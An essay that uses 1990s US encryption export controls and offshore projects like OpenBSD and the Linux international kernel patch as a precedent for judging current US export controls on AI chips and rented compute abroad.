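# OpenBSD and offshore cryptography as a precedent for AI export controls

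## What US encryption export rules covered and what they left open

During the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Some programmers responded by doing the work in other countries. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Calgary, and the international kernel patch, a file of cryptographic additions to the Linux kernel distributed from outside the United States, both offered encryption that an American project could not have posted online for the world without a licence. The US government now uses the same body of regulations to control exports of the advanced chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), which again raises the question of whether export controls cause the restricted work to move abroad.

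*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that if governments restrict access to AI models without offering a supervised alternative, much of the demand shifts to informal channels, offshore providers and smugglers. The encryption rules are a finished episode, so we can check that kind of claim against them.

An *export control* is a rule that requires a government licence before a product, software or technical knowledge goes to foreign countries or persons. *Re-export* means sending an item of US origin from one foreign country to another, which US law can still restrict. A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), known in the 1990s as the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), is in charge of these controls.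 *Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. *Weights* are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model, and an *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are a computer file, much like encryption software, while compute depends on hardware that has to be manufactured and shipped.

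### From munition to Commerce Department item

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, a cipher he had devised. Its source code (the human-readable text of a program) filled fewer than four printed pages. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), officials replied that he needed a licence for the code, for his academic paper about it and for a set of instructions in plain English. They did not drop the claim over the paper until June 1995, after he had sued.

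President Bill Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's control at the end of 1996, under rules that treated it differently from other software. Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) directed officials to control encryption software because of what it can do, regardless of any information it might also convey. The order also exempted encryption from the "foreign availability" provisions, which ordinarily let exporters argue that a control is pointless because foreigners already have the goods. Commerce could still consider foreign supply in particular cases but was not required to.

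The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) then set out the detailed regulations. It required a licence for every destination except Canada and sorted products largely by key length. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who tries them all faces about 1.1 trillion possibilities with a 40-bit key and about 72 quadrillion (65,536 times as many) with a 56-bit key. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could be exported after a one-time review, sometimes completed within seven working days. Until the end of 1998, companies could also export 56-bit products if they filed a plan to develop "key recovery" (a way for officials with legal authority to read the data without the user's knowledge) and reported progress every six months. Products that already had key recovery could qualify for export at any key length. Most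 other strong encryption needed a licence, decided case by case.

That system made some sense for a company with a legal department but was of little use to people who gave source code away. US regulations normally exempt published software, but BXA withdrew that exemption for encryption. Putting encryption code on a website or public file server counted as an export unless the operator checked that every computer requesting it was in the United States, warned the recipient about the law and obtained an acknowledgment. A printed book containing the same code could be sent anywhere, although BXA reserved the right to restrict pages that a scanner could easily read.

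The controls also applied to American code abroad. A foreign product is ordinarily exempt from US re-export rules if its controlled American content stays below 10 to 25 per cent of its value, depending on the destination, as Baker and Hintze (1997) explain in *Canadian Export Controls on Encryption Products and Technology*. Encryption had no such threshold. American encryption code kept its US origin even when foreigners had "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it with their own, in BXA's wording.

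The rules also required US citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States to get a licence before giving foreigners technical assistance intended to help them develop strong encryption abroad. Teaching a cryptography class did not by itself establish that intent, even if foreign students attended.

BXA gave encryption *code* its own definition of export, which covered online posting and transfers to foreign embassies and affiliates inside the United States. Encryption *technology*, the know-how for making encryption products, stayed under the ordinary deemed-export rule. That rule affected hiring because foreign employees of American computer companies needed an export licence to work on encryption in the United States until January 2000, according to USIA (2000).

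### The import trap

The rules applied only to code located in the United States, code of US origin, and people under US jurisdiction. A cipher that a Finn wrote in Finland, without American code or help, was not covered. Importing it into the United States was also legal, because the rules restricted only exports.

Adding a foreign-written cipher to Linux in the United States would have made the whole kernel, the core of the operating system, subject to export licensing. Suppose a programmer in Helsinki writes a cipher and puts it on a Finnish server, and a maintainer in the United States lawfully downloads it and merges it into the kernel. The kernel can now encrypt, so it meets BXA's definition of encryption software, and posting the next release on a public server is an export that needs a licence. This is true even though a Finn wrote the cipher and anyone can still download the original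 from the Finnish server, since Clinton's order had ruled out the foreign-availability argument. Because the kernel is released as one body of source code, the disk drivers and memory management can't be exported without a licence either, even though the cipher takes up only a few pages.

Tet, a contributor to the Linux kernel mailing list, concluded from the same Finnish example that if the kernel was based in the United States, it had to be distributed without cryptography, and users elsewhere had to get the patches and apply them themselves. Even making room for the patches was risky because, according to Baker and Hintze, a program with an interface specifically designed for inserting encryption fell under the same controls as if the encryption were already there. US officials called this category "crypto with a hole."

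### Canada, and the exemption for free software

Canada was unusual because American encryption could go there without a licence, and Canadian law allowed free software to be re-exported. The *Export Control List*, as published by OpenBSD, exempts software "in the public domain", which it defines as software available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not disqualify software, so the definition fits free software released under a copyright licence.

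Plumb (1996), in *Canada allows crypto exports*, had tested this by filing export applications. He reported that Canadian software without limits on distribution needed no paperwork, so long as the author explicitly stated that there were no limits. Cryptographic software from third countries also needed no paperwork, but American software did.

That last point came up for OpenBSD in October 1996, when a participant on a mailing list for NetBSD, another free operating system, observed that American cryptography could go to Canada but not onward from there. Mynhier (1996) then asked whether OpenBSD's developers had written their cryptography in Canada or received it from the United States, and, if they had received it, whether they could lawfully export it again. A few weeks later, Johnson (1996) found a notice on OpenBSD's website saying that exports from Canada to the world were legal, and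 suggested that Linux might want a "Canadian connection" too. Losh (1997) took OpenBSD's side, arguing that anyone could re-export free code from Canada without a licence, but added that only non-Americans, or people outside the United States, were doing the serious cryptographic work. That precaution would have been odd if sending American code through Canada really freed it from export restrictions.

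The two sides were partly talking about different laws. Canada controlled goods of US origin, but officials generally stopped treating a product as American once more than half its value came from work done elsewhere. US law had no such cut-off for encryption. Under Baker and Hintze's analysis of mass-market software, a Canadian program with 10 per cent American content would probably be allowed under Canadian law and still need US permission for re-export, while one with no American content should be allowed under both. An exporter with Canadian permission could therefore still break US law, though the risk of prosecution may have been modest. Plumb knew of no case in which the US government had charged a Canadian exporter who had Canadian permission. A project that wanted to be safe under both laws had to exclude American code entirely.

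Digital Data Security Limited, a company selling an encryption toolkit, traced Canada's exemption to COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western states coordinated export controls. COCOM's members had exempted all public-domain and mass-market software, and its successor, the 33-state Wassenaar Arrangement, inherited the exemption. In December 1998, Wassenaar's members limited the mass-market exemption for encryption products to those with keys of up to 64 bits. They also agreed to maintain the existing exemption for public-domain software, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters*.

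The GNU Project, which develops free software, had feared the opposite and begun preparing for it. When the text came out, the project's members concluded that the exemption seemed to cover free software and that their fear had probably been a false alarm. The United States also belonged to Wassenaar, but it had excluded encryption from its own version of the exemption. Free software projects could work in the gap between what the Wassenaar countries had agreed to control and what the United States controlled on its own.

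### The January 2000 rule and its causes

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) loosened the rules sharply on 14 January 2000 with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Anyone could now export publicly available encryption source code without review after sending BXA its web address or a copy, provided the code carried no agreement to pay a fee or royalty on products built with it. BXA estimated that the notice would take five minutes. In *2.4 and Strong Cryptography*, Warfield (2000) summed up the draft rules for his fellow Linux developers as "tell us where it is and then do it". Exporters still could not knowingly send the code to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there. They could also help foreigners who were working with the code.

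Binaries, the compiled programs that most people install, still needed a one-time technical review, even when the source code was public and the download was free. When a developer raised this on the Linux kernel mailing list, Machek (2000) replied that the cryptography should go into the source and that the companies packaging Linux could handle the rest.

The government's reasons for giving way are harder to establish. Bernstein's lawsuit may have been one. In August 1997 a district judge found the Commerce regulations unconstitutional but suspended her order pending appeal. On 6 May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that a licensing system with no firm time limits and no judicial review was an unlawful prior restraint on speech. The judges expressly left compiled code undecided. The best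 evidence that the lawsuit influenced the government is that BXA's later rule drew nearly the same line, leaving source code free and binaries under review.

However, no appellate decision compelled the rule when it took effect. The White House announced its new encryption policy on 16 September 1999, while the ruling stood, but on 30 September the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing, as the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* recounts. Even before the withdrawal, Sumner (1999) had pointed out to Linux developers that the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind only the western states. The government still had reason to change the rules before it lost again at the rehearing, though this is an inference from the sequence of events. BXA said it wanted, "in part", to take account of open source development.

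Industry pressure better explains the rest of the rule, most of which concerns commercial products. *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) report covering 1997, counted 1,488 licence applications in nine months. BXA approved 1,075 of them, worth $3.3 billion, and rejected only 20, worth $1.1 million. The controls were probably stricter than those figures suggest, since a company that expected a refusal could weaken its product or not apply. In the 2000 rule, BXA acknowledged companies' worry that the European Union would let encryption circulate freely among its members and some other countries, and promised that American exporters would not suffer as a result. BXA lists IBM, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems among the commenters on the rule, but comments filed after publication are weak evidence of what caused it.

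The government's own account gives the least support to the foreign availability argument, which held that the controls were futile because strong encryption was already on sale abroad. In its report on 1997, BXA cited a 1995 study, done with the National Security Agency, that had found claims of widespread foreign supply inaccurate, and it judged American products superior on the whole. Critics answered with counts of foreign encryption products. The promise about Europe suggests that officials took foreign competition more seriously by 2000, but they promised to protect American sales and did not concede that the controls had failed to keep encryption out of foreign hands.

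## How OpenBSD and the Linux kernel patch were built outside the United States

A free software project had to keep American code and American help out of its cryptography to avoid the US controls, and both OpenBSD and the makers of the Linux kernel patch did so. OpenBSD's developers ran their whole project from Canada, so they could build in encryption wherever they wanted. By 1998 Linux releases were coming out of the United States, so the Linux developers had to keep strong encryption in a separate patch that users applied to the kernel themselves.

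### OpenBSD's rules

Theo de Raadt, a programmer in Calgary, started OpenBSD in 1995 as a split from NetBSD. The project did not let US citizens, or foreigners working in the United States, write cryptographic code. The plainest statement of this rule came in December 2010, after de Raadt published an email claiming that the FBI had paid developers a decade earlier to hide backdoors in the system (de Raadt, *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC*, 2010). A reply from the project, reproduced in Slashdot's *FBI Alleged To Have Backdoored OpenBSD's IPSEC Stack*, cited the rule as a reason to think direct interference unlikely. The day after he published the email, de Raadt confirmed in another message, *OpenBSD Paradox* (2010), that the rule had always held.

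Messages from the 1990s agree with OpenBSD's account of its rules, which the project had reason to make sound strict because it was under accusation. Stone (1997), in *Strategy for completion of Kerberos IV integration?*, quotes Todd Miller of the University of Colorado as writing that US citizens could not work on OpenBSD's cryptography. Keromytis and colleagues (1999), in *Cryptography in OpenBSD*, added a disclaimer that everyone doing such work did it outside countries whose laws limited it. When Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, credited the US Naval Research Laboratory with cryptographic work on OpenBSD, Hornstein (1999), in *Releases*, replied that he had looked and found none, only some code for setting IPsec policy. Hornstein worked at the laboratory, so he was not neutral, but he invited anyone with contrary evidence to produce it.

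Americans could work on everything else, including code closely related to the cryptography. IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic packet by packet, also handles compressed packets and packets wrapped without encryption, and Americans could write those parts. De Raadt argued that they could also write a driver for an encryption chip, because the driver only moves data and the chip does the encrypting. BXA might not have agreed, since the controls also covered "crypto with a hole". The driver work he was defending began in December 1999, only a month before the rules loosened, so any disagreement could have mattered only briefly.

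The project was stricter with outside code. According to OpenBSD's *Cryptography* page, the project's cryptographic components came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Greece, Norway and Sweden. Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity across a network, came from Sweden. Miller said the IPsec code came from Greece. Stone supposed he meant John Ioannidis's code, which was originally written for Linux and NetBSD. When a US-written driver for an encryption card was available, OpenBSD's developers wrote their own, which also fitted better with their IPsec code. They compiled release binaries in Canada, Sweden and Germany to keep them free of "tainting", because a binary compiled in the United States would have been an American export.

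The rule also affected where developers worked. SSH is a program for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection, unlike older tools such as telnet, which sent passwords unencrypted. OpenBSD's developers found an old version of SSH under a free licence. They added it to their system as OpenSSH in September 1999, according to Unangst's *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (2015). One of them, Niels Provos, was a German citizen at a university in Michigan. He crossed the border to Windsor, Ontario, to do his share of the work, according to Linux Today's *How SSH was freed*.

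Working abroad did not solve the problem of US patents, so the developers moved patented components such as the RSA algorithm into external libraries. OpenSSH still spread quickly. According to OpenSSH's *Project History*, Damien Miller, Philip Hands and others started porting it to Linux and other Unix systems almost as soon as the first version shipped.

### Whether the law put OpenBSD in Canada

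De Raadt already lived in Calgary, and Assange argued in 1999 that OpenBSD was based there mainly because de Raadt "had it cushy". This suggests that avoiding US regulation was not the main reason for the location.

In October 1996, shortly before an OpenBSD release, de Raadt told NetBSD users that his system came with encryption fully integrated (*Two Copies of Libcrypt?*, 1996). He said this was possible because OpenBSD shipped from Canada, where officials had told him that free cryptography was exportable. NetBSD kept its encryption programs in separate archives that people outside the United States were not supposed to download. FreeBSD, a related system, supplied encryption to foreigners through a site in South Africa. De Raadt described OpenBSD's approach as "Make the americans suffer for their countries laws", in the hope that their government would eventually wise up. He was describing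 an advantage he had noticed and meant to use, not a reason for moving.

The export rules probably determined what went into OpenBSD and who wrote it, but not where the project was based. FreeS/WAN, a project to bring IPsec to Linux, is a much better example of work that went abroad because of the law. Its founder, John Gilmore, was a Californian who had grown wealthy at Sun Microsystems and who also backed Bernstein's lawsuit. He knew plenty of cryptographers near his home but could not use them. Hum reports in *Privacy's champions or a security threat?* that he turned first to two Greek programmers and then to a Canadian team of six.

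### A patch for Linux

Gilmore had chosen Linux because in 1996 it was the only major operating system maintained outside the United States. In *crypto networking code*, Gilmore (1996) wanted IPsec in the main kernel, with each release finally assembled in a "free country" such as Finland. But Linus Torvalds, who led the kernel's development, was about to move to America, and Gilmore admitted that he did not know how the move would affect the plan. The move ended the plan, because a kernel released from the United States could not include even a foreign cipher without a licence.

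By August 1998, programmers abroad had written several separate encryption add-ons for the Linux kernel. That month Alexander Kjeldaas, who worked at a company in Trondheim, Norway, proposed combining them in one "international" patch. Users would no longer have to find each add-on, and there would no longer be five copies of the same cipher. He also expected more users to bring more testers and therefore better code. His site would host a copy of the official kernel archive with the patch added, so that other archives abroad could copy his site instead of the official one.

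Kjeldaas called the site kerneli.org, using the "i" that marked the international edition of PGP, an email encryption program. One developer complained that the address was designed to look official. In *Domain cloning*, Kjeldaas (1998) answered that the resemblance was deliberate, because he wanted people to fetch the kernel and the patch together, with "only one small extra step".

By October 1998 the patch contained ENskip, which encrypted network traffic, and modules for encrypting disks with any of four ciphers. Kjeldaas (1998), in *International kernel patch v2.1.129.2*, began moving the ciphers into a common library that other parts of the kernel could call. The release of January 1999 added more ciphers and came with a warning to treat it as alpha software. It also included a version of Rijndael that compiled but did not work properly, so Kjeldaas had switched it off. (Rijndael later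 became the US government's encryption standard.)

The difference from OpenBSD affected both convenience and what developers could build. OpenBSD's programmers could assume that every copy of the system had strong cryptography, so they used it for password storage, network traffic and login. They even drew process numbers from the same random-number generator. Developers of US-based systems had to be able to produce an export version without encryption. Unangst recalls that this made encryption hard to integrate throughout the system. No part of the standard Linux kernel could depend on code that most users did not have.

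### What the separation cost

The patch had security flaws, and the rules made them harder to fix. In November 1998 a contributor who signed as Reed reported two problems with its disk encryption. The first was that identical 512-byte blocks of data produced identical encrypted blocks, so a person without the key could see where data repeated. Within each block, the software mixed every piece of text with the encrypted piece before it to hide repetition. The first piece had nothing before it and needed a starting value, but the patch always used zero. Kjeldaas (1998), in *kerneli blowfish/twofish compromised?*, agreed that this was a weakness and calculated that 200 kilobytes of zeros would produce 400 matching blocks.

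The second problem looked worse. If the kernel ever asked the Blowfish module to encrypt an amount of data that was not a multiple of 512 bytes, the module copied the data to the disk unencrypted. Kjeldaas thought the kernel never made such a request, but he removed the code that did the copying in a release the next day.

Reed had already written a fix for the repeated blocks, a few lines of code that used each block's number as its starting value, and he offered it to anyone in the United States or Canada. Kjeldaas would not take the code and asked for a description in words, from which he would write the change himself. Reed did not think that would be very productive. Perry Harrington, another participant, defended the refusal as a way to avoid allegations of export violations, and noted that the alternative was to print the patch and mail it. Oliver Xymoron then set up a mailing list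 to develop ways of doing something similar, starting with a gateway from postal mail to email.

FreeS/WAN was just as strict. Its *Cryptography Export Restrictions* ruled out "even small bug fixes" from US citizens or residents. Americans could still report bugs on the public mailing list, where the project considered their reports protected by the right to free speech.

The patch also had trouble keeping up with the kernel. In January 2000 Pam was adapting it from Australia because the version on kerneli.org was for the older 2.2 series (Pam 2000, *Linux crypto patch for 2.3 kernels*). Later that year Hansen applied it to the kernel shipped by Red Hat, a leading Linux company, but the build failed and Hansen did not know how to fix it (Hansen 2000, *anyone international patches merged with rh kernel rpm?*). In May 2002 Ambrosius complained that the patch was rarely updated and that nobody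 seemed to use it (Ambrosius 2002, *Linux crypto?*). These are individual complaints, and the last is too sweeping, because Cooke and Bryson found that several Linux distributions had been shipping encrypted-disk support for over a year (Cooke and Bryson 2003, *Strong Cryptography in the Linux Kernel*). Still, Kjeldaas's one small extra step was clearly too difficult for some people who wanted to take it.

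### After the rules loosened

When BXA freed public encryption source code for export in January 2000, the kernel's maintainers did not immediately merge the patch. H. Peter Anvin (2000) wrote that lawyers were reviewing the new rules. Gilmore (2000), in *current IPSEC/SKIP implementations?*, told the kernel developers that they were free to take FreeS/WAN's code, but that his project would keep refusing American contributions for at least a few months.

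FreeS/WAN was still refusing American code more than two years later. Henry Spencer, who led the Canadian team, explained in August 2000 that accepting such code would be "all but irrevocable", because it would be hard to prove later that all of it had been removed. Gilmore (2001), in *FreeSWAN & US export controls*, added that the US government had changed its rules voluntarily, so no court ruling prevented it from changing them back. He was answering an anonymous critic who claimed that the ban on American code was now what was holding back encryption in Linux.

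In May 2002 David Miller, an American who maintained the Linux kernel's networking code, called FreeS/WAN unacceptable because he could not maintain code that he was not allowed to edit. Its licence let anyone modify it, so he could presumably have made his own version, but the project's Canadian developers would not have taken his changes back. Miller and Alexey Kuznetsov wrote a new IPsec implementation instead. The project's refusal to accept changes from Americans, which had made it possible to publish the code worldwide, kept it out of the kernel it was written for.

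The new IPsec code needed ciphers inside the kernel. James Morris, a consultant in Sydney, wrote a general cryptographic interface with Miller and Jean-François Dive, and Torvalds merged it into version 2.5.45, which he announced on 30 October 2002, almost three years after the rule change. LWN's *Kernel development* called it the first serious cryptography in the main kernel. Morris's *The Linux Kernel Cryptographic API* gives the immediate reason as the need to support IPsec before the kernel closed to new features. Kernel developers also drew on the offshore work. Morris's source code credits Kjeldaas for portions of it, and Cooke and Bryson report that developers were using OpenBSD's design as a model for supporting encryption hardware.

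OpenBSD had no separate cryptography patch to merge, and it has not visibly changed its policy. Its cryptography page still invites "non-American" cryptographers to help.

### How much encryption came from abroad

OpenBSD and the Linux patch were a small part of the cryptography that programmers outside the United States produced. The best count is in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University. The researchers updated an older database by posting a request for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. The web searches supplied most of the new entries.

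| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |

Britain had the most products (139), followed by Germany (104) and Canada. At least 167 of the 805 products used ciphers classed as strong in the survey, such as Triple DES or Blowfish. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average.

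The figures show that strong encryption was available abroad, but not that export controls caused the growth. The internet was expanding quickly, and many of the new products were for secure email or private networks, which people would have wanted anyway. The researchers did not update their 1997 count of 963 American products, though they expected it had risen too, so there is no way to tell whether the foreign share was growing. Some of the increase came from better searching. Mexico went from one product to six because the team discovered one company, founded in 1996, that sold five. A count also gives a hobbyist's free program the same weight as a product with thousands of corporate customers. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research.

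The case for a causal link rests more on individual companies. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A US government advisory committee, whose report the survey reprints, credited it with half the European market. Some foreign sellers also advertised that American products meant red tape and might be weak. This is decent evidence that the controls helped some competitors, but it doesn't show how many of the 805 products existed because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues said they lacked the economic data needed to explain the growth.

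### Five conditions

Offshore cryptography worked because of five circumstances, and not all of them come with every controlled technology.

1. The knowledge was public. Bruce Schneier, an American, had published the design of Blowfish, so a programmer anywhere could write a working version without receiving any American code. Kjeldaas could offer to rebuild Reed's fix from a description for the same reason.

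2. The tools were cheap. A programmer needed an ordinary computer and somewhere to put the files, and registering a domain name like kerneli.org cost $50 a year. Even FreeS/WAN, which had a rich backer, needed only six people.

3. A capable country was willing to host the work. Canada and Norway both let people publish free encryption software. FreeS/WAN's developers expected that if Canada changed its mind, others would continue from copies in countries that had not.

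4. US law did not reach work that was foreign from start to finish. A project that kept out American code and American help had nothing for BXA to license. This is why Kjeldaas and de Raadt cared so much about who had typed what.

5. Americans could import the results. US law restricted only the outward journey, so offshore projects did not have to give up American users in order to escape American rules. AT&T used FreeS/WAN, and its developers believed that the US Army and Navy did too.

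## Whether AI computing power can move out of reach of US rules

Offshore cryptographers kept American products out of their work, but Chinese AI companies went abroad to use American chips that they could not import, which gave US officials something to regulate. The companies' experience tests three of the conditions that made offshore cryptography possible: cheap tools, a willing host country and law that did not reach foreign work.

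BIS began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank history of the controls, BIS at first relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips could exchange data and underestimated how much buyers could do with larger numbers of weaker chips. BIS revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS relaxed one control in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials decide case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200.

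### Renting chips in third countries

Until November 2026, the rules covered the shipment of chips but mostly not their rental. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A company in Beijing could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy, because the chips stayed with the data centre's owner. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a newspaper report that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, could still rent Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties after the 2022 controls stopped it from buying them.

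The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in all. The total overstates the company's business. It includes deposits, loans and overlapping agreements, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

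The records repeatedly list Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as a customer for computing services. Two entries describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for a total of 1,055 systems. Another describes a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered the same number of servers with H200 chips, for $547 million. The match suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers to rent to Alibaba, but the records do not name the final users.

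Four of the orders were for a total of 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips. These servers usually hold eight chips each, so Megaspeed may have ordered about 52,000 chips in those four deals.

The records do not show any hardware reaching China. The US government nevertheless blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 because it was concerned they might divert equipment to unauthorised users. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

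### The November 2026 rule

BIS introduced an interim final rule on 19 November 2026 to narrow the rental gap. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that it would stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The rule still works by controlling chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips within a country if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure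 of computing power.

Niels Provos only had to cross the border into Ontario to work on OpenSSH. But under the headquarters test, Alibaba can't avoid US rules by renting computing power through a Singapore subsidiary, because BIS looks at the parent company. Data centres and chip exporters have to check their customers' direct and indirect owners, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

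The rule also counts linked data centres together. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand. Each group is well below the threshold, and the two count together, and exceed it, only if the operator has networked the sites to work as one. A company could therefore split a large rental among separate sites, but this would make training a model harder, since the chips normally have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for customers is easier to divide among sites. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects that Chinese labs may train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

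A data centre can't avoid the rule by buying chips for one purpose and using them for another. If an operator in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local companies, it needs a licence before it switches more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers. Operators that were already providing that much to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

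The rule also has no *de minimis* allowance, the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, so a controlled US chip remains controlled after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server. The encryption rules had no such allowance either, but a programmer could get around that by using no American code.

The *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, makes that much harder with chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips largely in Taiwan, so a chip can travel from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States. US controls still apply to it. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in November 2026. If the encryption controls had worked the same way, a cipher written in Finland might have needed a US licence because its author had used an American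 compiler.

### Whether other countries will host the work

BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore open a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption does not cover the separate requirement for data centres that serve large Chinese customers.

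These countries had been willing hosts. Megaspeed's records list projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, including an $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of Malaysian data-centre capacity over seven years. But a country that hosts AI computing depends on the United States in a way that Canada did not when it hosted OpenBSD. Once published in Calgary, a cipher needed nothing more from an American supplier, but a data centre needs new chips to stay competitive, and the US government can refuse to license them.

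The rule also raises the possibility of import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting in response to countries that tolerate evasion, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Singapore's trade and digital ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using links to Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). This statement does not commit them to enforcing the US rule, and they were also asking companies what it would cost them.

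Private landlords may react faster than governments. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, a data-centre company, cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary after the United States blacklisted it. FreeS/WAN could have continued from copies in other countries, but a company that loses a data centre has to find another building and power supply, and possibly another set of chips.

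### What it costs to take part

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

Writing a cipher in the 1990s took one ordinary computer, whereas enough H100 servers to reach the threshold would cost about $23 million, not including a building or electricity. This estimate assumes a price of about $245,000 per server, the average in Megaspeed's largest order for H100s.

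The threshold is still low by the standards of AI development. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have about the same TPP rating as the H100. That is 2.7 times the threshold. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The largest American clusters exceed the threshold by much more. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that the first batch of chips for the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee would number 550,000. That is over 700 times the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold, and each of these chips is more than twice as powerful as an H100.

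So AI training on this scale is far from meeting the condition of cheap tools, which also makes it easier to police. Officials in the 1990s had to worry about anyone who could type out a few pages of code, while a company training a large model needs thousands of chips, a large electricity supply and usually rented data center space.

### Chips made in China

The closest equivalent to a cipher written entirely abroad would be a chip designed and made without American technology. China has made progress towards producing its own. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although US controls were meant to limit Chinese factories to much less advanced chips. BIS can claim authority over chips that a Chinese factory makes with American equipment, but it has few practical ways to stop that factory from selling them to customers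 in China.

The number of chips is still a serious problem for China. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work, though China has plenty of electricity.

DeepSeek has adapted its models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but this does not show that the chips can replace Nvidia's for training. Training depends more than running a model does on large numbers of chips working together reliably for weeks.

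### Whether the controls have failed

Smuggling gives critics of the chip controls their most concrete evidence. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary. If that is right, the chips would need about fifteen times the capacity Megaspeed agreed to lease in its $897 million Malaysian deal.

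Leakage on that scale would mean the controls are very porous, but not that they have no effect. Apex was arranging to pay billions of dollars for computing power in Southeast Asia during the same period. Alibaba would have had less reason to do that if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted at home.

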